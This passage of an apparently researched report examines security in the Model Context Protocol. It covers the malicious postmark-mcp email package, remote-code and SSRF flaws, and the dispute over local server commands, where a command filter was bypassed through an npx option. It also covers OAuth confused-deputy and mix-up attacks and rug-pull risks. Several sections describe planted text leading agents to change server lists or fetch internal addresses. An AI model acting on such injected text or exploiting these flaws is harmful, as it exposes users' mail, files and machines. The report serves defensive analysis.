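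Many of these servers may be short-lived experiments, since 41.6% of those Padilla confirmed had disappeared three days later. *Same Name, Different Server*, a September 2026 survey, estimates lower exposure, with one in nine scanned servers allowing some access without a login. It reports a rate of high-severity problems of about 7.6% and attributes them mainly to defaults that leave access open rather than to sophisticated attacks.

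### A malicious server with real users

The clearest case of a malicious MCP server used against real people is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. It let an agent send email through the Postmark service. According to The Hacker News (2025), it copied a legitimate library of the same name by Postmark's developers. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address controlled by the malicious package's developer.

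The security company Koi discovered the change and called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also dates the theft to version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation after Koi contacted them, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding mail.

The agent made an ordinary request to send an email, and the server added the extra recipient after receiving it, so the attack did not rely on prompt injection. A model that resisted every hidden instruction would have made the same request, and an approval dialog would have shown the user nothing wrong. Pinning the tool's description would not have helped either, though users who kept an earlier version of the package would have been safe.

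Anyone who sent email using version 1.0.16 had it copied to the developer, but the number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that a fifth of these represented active users, counted them as 300 organisations and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi described the result as a guess and named no victims.

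Other evidence points to a lower number. Paubox, an email security company, put total downloads at 1,643. That count includes the harmless versions and may include repeat downloads by the same person or automated system. ThaiCERT also reports in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version, although Koi described it as trusted for months before it turned malicious.

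Malicious npm packages are also an older and larger problem than MCP. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that earlier the same month, a single phishing email had let an attacker compromise at least 18 npm packages with nearly two billion downloads. MCP adds to the problem through the kind of access it gives such a package. For example, people install an email server so that an agent can send their mail through it, and they often don't check each message.

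### Flaws in honest software

Other security reports concern honest mistakes by developers. Two of the best-known flaws from 2025 could give an attacker control of a user's computer. One, listed in a public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. The program did not check who was sending it commands, so a malicious web page open in a developer's browser could run programs on the developer's machine.

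CVE-2025-6514 affected mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists it as a flaw that let an untrusted server run commands on the user's computer. The server could do this during the connection, before the model had called any tool. The researchers who disclosed the two flaws showed what an attacker could do but did not report any victims.

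Servers from several unrelated organisations have had a different flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. For example, if a company's MCP server fetches web pages for an agent, text planted on a page could direct the agent to request an address inside the company's network. The server can reach that address even though the attacker can't, and it will fetch the internal page unless it checks where the address leads.

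Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found this type of flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it, according to Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026). Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10 and was in a server that connects agents to databases. JPMorgan's server had one tool that checked addresses against an approved list before fetching documents, but a second tool fetched from any address it received.

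These are a researcher's findings, not reports of break-ins, and most details come from Mohiuddin's own account. Google's security advisory separately confirms the flaw in its server and credits Mohiuddin. Mohiuddin said that as of October 2026, five US federal MCP servers, including one that handles veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

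## Who should make tool connections safe, and what have MCP's revisions changed?

The November 2025 revision of the MCP specification sets out how hosts should protect users, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. It tells hosts to get the user's explicit consent before any tool call, and to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce consent because it governs the messages between client and server, and a host sends the same message whether or not it asked the user.

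Most of the current rules on consent are recommendations. Specifications mark requirements with "must" and advice with "should". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, uses only "should" for letting a person refuse tool calls and for showing confirmation prompts. It uses "must" for distrusting annotations, a server's labels for how a tool behaves, unless the server is trusted. Each host decides which servers to trust, and MCP's maintainers concede that most treat installation as the sign of trust. In those hosts, a poisoned server becomes trusted as soon as a user installs it. Even a host that distrusts a description normally has to load it into the model's context, because the model needs it to use the tool.

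### Three views of who is responsible

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA blamed the protocol's loose design, which it compared to that of early web protocols. Developers can leave out login, and those who include it often don't separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. The agency concluded that MCP's security depends on how careful each implementer is. Still, most of its advice is for organisations that run MCP. It recommends confining each tool with the operating system's sandboxing features, logging every call, and treating one tool's output as untrusted input to the next.

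MCP's maintainers put enforcement in the parts of a system that can block an action, such as the host, the sandbox around a server, network controls and the authorization system. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each known attack to the layer that could stop it earliest. It describes the host as uniquely well placed, because the host has access to both the model's intended actions and the tools' capabilities. The maintainers may be right about where protection belongs, but the paper also found that existing defences cluster around tools, with gaps in hosts, network connections and the registries that distribute servers.

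Simon Willison and others trace the problem to the models, which cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in the data they read. The maintainers accept this. If they are right, a better protocol or host can limit what a deceived agent does but cannot stop it from being deceived. This weakness does not explain every failure, though. Some of the attacks in the largest dispute over MCP's design did not need a model.

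### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, a report on the stdio transport, in which the host starts a local server by running a command. If the process isn't an MCP server, the connection fails, but the command has already run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post on the findings, presents this order of events as the central flaw, although the host has to run a process before it can test the response. Any protection therefore has to check the command beforehand or confine the process.

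A user who writes the command gains nothing from this that they could not do in a terminal. The danger arises when someone else can influence the command, which OX Security found could happen in several ways:

- Some AI frameworks let people add MCP servers through a web page. If the page is on the internet and requires no login, any visitor can supply a command. flyingpenguin reports 915 publicly reachable installations of one such framework, LangFlow.
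- Planted text can lead the agent in a code editor to change the editor's list of servers. In the editor Windsurf, the attack needed no action from the user. Cursor's developers replied that their users have to accept the edit.
- A user may install a malicious server from a public registry. OX Security submitted a test listing to 11 registries, and 9 accepted it.

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. It estimated that up to 200,000 instances in total were vulnerable, not that this many had been broken into. The company has a commercial interest in the finding, since the same report advertises its products for detecting the flaw. flyingpenguin also promotes its author's own security gateway.

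OX Security asked Anthropic to change the official software kits so that every application built on them would inherit the protection. According to flyingpenguin, it proposed four measures:

- starting servers only from a declared manifest, instead of from any command string
- allowing only approved commands by default
- requiring developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before variable input can reach a command
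- having marketplaces demand manifests signed by a verified developer

Anthropic declined, replying that the behaviour is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and "does represent a secure default", but it added a warning to its documentation that developers should use such connections with caution. The makers of LangChain, a popular agent framework, said application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. Google called the behaviour in its Gemini CLI a known issue, with no fix planned soon.

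Flowise, another tool for building agents, shows how hard that responsibility is to meet. Its developers had restricted commands to an approved list and removed special characters. OX Security got past the filter in one step with an option that makes npx, an approved program, run another command. This weakens the argument that developers can simply clean their inputs, but also OX Security's own proposal for a list of approved commands. Because npx is a common way to start servers written in JavaScript, a useful list would probably have to include it and check its options too.

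The "dangerous mode" switch looks more promising, because it would stop developers from unknowingly exposing a command to outsiders. But the developers of a framework built to let users add servers would still turn it on.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that stdio "itself is not inherently vulnerable" and makes hosts responsible for protection. A host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact, untruncated command and get approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox. Approval does nothing when the attacker is the person filling in the web form, whereas a sandbox limits the damage however the command arrived. The dispute therefore supports both the critics' complaint about unsafe defaults and the maintainers' view that confinement outside the protocol is the stronger remedy.

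### Tool annotations

There is a similar disagreement about annotations, which the March 2025 revision introduced. Four of them are yes-or-no labels for whether a tool only reads data, whether it can make destructive changes, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A host can use them to skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool or show a warning before a deletion. If a label is missing, the host should assume the riskier answer.

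In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, the maintainers described what these labels can achieve. During the original design, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers had asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling all the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

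Servers write their own labels, so an unverified label cannot be a guarantee. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. If the host skips confirmation for read-only tools, that server gets less scrutiny than an honest one that labels its deletion tool correctly. The maintainers therefore tell developers who need a guarantee to use sandboxing or network controls. Even accurate labels may not reveal an attack, because an email tool that secretly copies messages to its developer, as postmark-mcp did, could carry the same four labels as an honest one.

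Labels are more useful when the server labels its tools accurately and the danger comes from planted text. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, one of five proposals open at the time of the post. With such labels, a host could detect when a session combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and could require approval for outgoing actions once the agent has read untrusted content. This could have helped in the attack on GitHub's server, because GitHub had no reason to mislabel its tools. But in March 2026 no host showed annotations in its approval prompts.

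### Whether hosts ask before acting

The maintainers' position depends on hosts applying safeguards, but most of the applications Majeed and colleagues studied do not ask the user before a tool runs. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of applications, was to keep logs and let users enable or disable tools in advance. A fifth had neither an approval step nor a way to restrict which tools the model could call. In NextChat, one of the applications, the code logs the model's request and passes it straight to the tool.

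Even the 37.2% of applications that ask for approval may not ask every time. Majeed and colleagues count 5ire as having an approval step, although its users can choose to let a tool run "always". The remaining applications may still be protected, because the researchers looked for approval steps, lists of enabled tools and logs but did not count sandboxes. The maintainers note that developers of autonomous agents often regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Nearly a third of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure, where asking for approval before each call may make little sense.

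### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

The MCP specification has moved furthest from advice to requirements on authorization. The first release had no general authorization framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). The user logs in with an authorization server, which sends the client a temporary code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in its requests to the MCP server.

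Since June 2025, clients have had to request each token for one particular server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), require servers to reject tokens not issued for them and forbid them to pass a client's token to another service. A malicious server that receives a user's token should therefore be unable to use it elsewhere.

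In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog added a recommended way for clients to identify themselves, by publishing a description at a web address they control. The July 2026 revision deprecated the older method, in which a client registered automatically with each authorization server.

The rules also address a confused deputy, though of a different kind from the one in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT. Suppose an MCP server gives many clients access to another company's file service, and the service knows that server by a single fixed identity. The attack then proceeds as follows:

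1. The user approves the MCP server's access, and the file service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts a login for it.
3. When the user clicks the link, the file service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and reaches the user's files.

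To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the file service. This approval would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, in which an application the user had already approved followed instructions in hostile text.

The July 2026 revision added a defence against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one authorization server tries to make the client send it a code that an honest server issued. MCP is especially exposed to this attack because a single client connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client now records which issuer it expects before the user logs in. If the response names an issuer, the client must check that the two match before it redeems the code.

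The check offers no protection when an honest authorization server doesn't identify itself in the response, and the specification says only that servers "should" do so. According to the Model Context Protocol draft, the check also doesn't help if the client got the expected issuer from a source it never validated. The maintainers intend to require clients, in a future version, to reject responses without an issuer.

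A related change covers the credentials a client uses to identify itself to an authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must store them under the name of the issuer that granted them and never use them with another issuer. If an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again. A malicious server therefore cannot collect a compliant client's old credentials by redirecting it to a new authorization server.

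These measures protect logins, codes and tokens, but they do not stop tool poisoning or planted text. A deceived agent still acts with a valid token, as in the attack on GitHub's server. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the authorization vendor Permit.io, notes more generally that OAuth establishes delegated access but does not determine whether a particular tool call should run.

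Narrower permissions would at least limit the damage, and the official guidance recommends starting with a minimal set. But if a server does not specify which permissions a client needs, the guidance is for the client to request every permission the server lists. Authorization also remains optional, so a server may have none of these protections.

### The stateless design

Before July 2026, a remote server could give the client a session identifier, which the client had to send with every later request. Someone who stole the identifier might be able to impersonate the client. The new revision removes these sessions and lets a server prompt the user only while handling a client's request. Akamai, which sells security services, says the revision eliminates session hijacking and unsolicited prompts but warns that it creates other opportunities for abuse.

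Servers can now keep track of work that spans several calls by returning an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. A shopping server, for example, can create a basket and return a handle for it. An attacker who obtains or guesses the handle could change someone else's basket if the server does not check who owns it. Under the official guidance, servers should tie each handle to the logged-in user. Servers without a login can only make handles hard to guess and let them expire. Unlike the old session identifiers, handles also pass through the model's context, so an attacker could use planted text to try to make the model disclose one.

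Akamai also warns of phishing through the interactive pages that servers can now supply for hosts to display. Users may trust such a page because it appears inside an application they know. Hosts can review page templates before displaying them and must sandbox the pages, but a sandbox does not stop a user from typing a password into a convincing form. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overall effect as shifting responsibility from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

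The revision deprecates Roots, a feature that lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. Roots were only advisory, as IntuitionLabs points out, and never prevented a server from opening other files. Backslash Security, another vendor, argues that deprecating them removes a structural limit on file access, but this complaint seems weaker. An operating-system sandbox can impose that limit with or without Roots.

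### Checking that a description is the approved one

The current specification gives a client no built-in way to verify that a tool's description is the one the user approved. A tool definition has fields for a name, a description, the expected inputs and outputs, and annotations, but none for a version, a hash or a signature. A server's list of tools may change, and servers that support change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients, but an operator planning a rug pull has a reason not to send it.

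The revision forbids servers from varying the tool list between connections, but they may still vary it according to the user's credentials, so that people see only the tools they have permission to use. A client therefore cannot treat a difference between two users' lists as a sign of tampering.

A host can still pin the approved description on its own. Several proposals would standardise such checks. SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July list of changes does not include it. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, covers signed tool definitions and rug-pull detection. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) would place the check in a gateway between the host and the server.

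A published hash would add little protection against a malicious server, which could publish a new hash along with its new description. The client would still have to compare the new hash with the one it saved at approval. A signature would help more because it could show that someone other than the original developer had altered the description, but it would not expose a developer who signs a hostile one.
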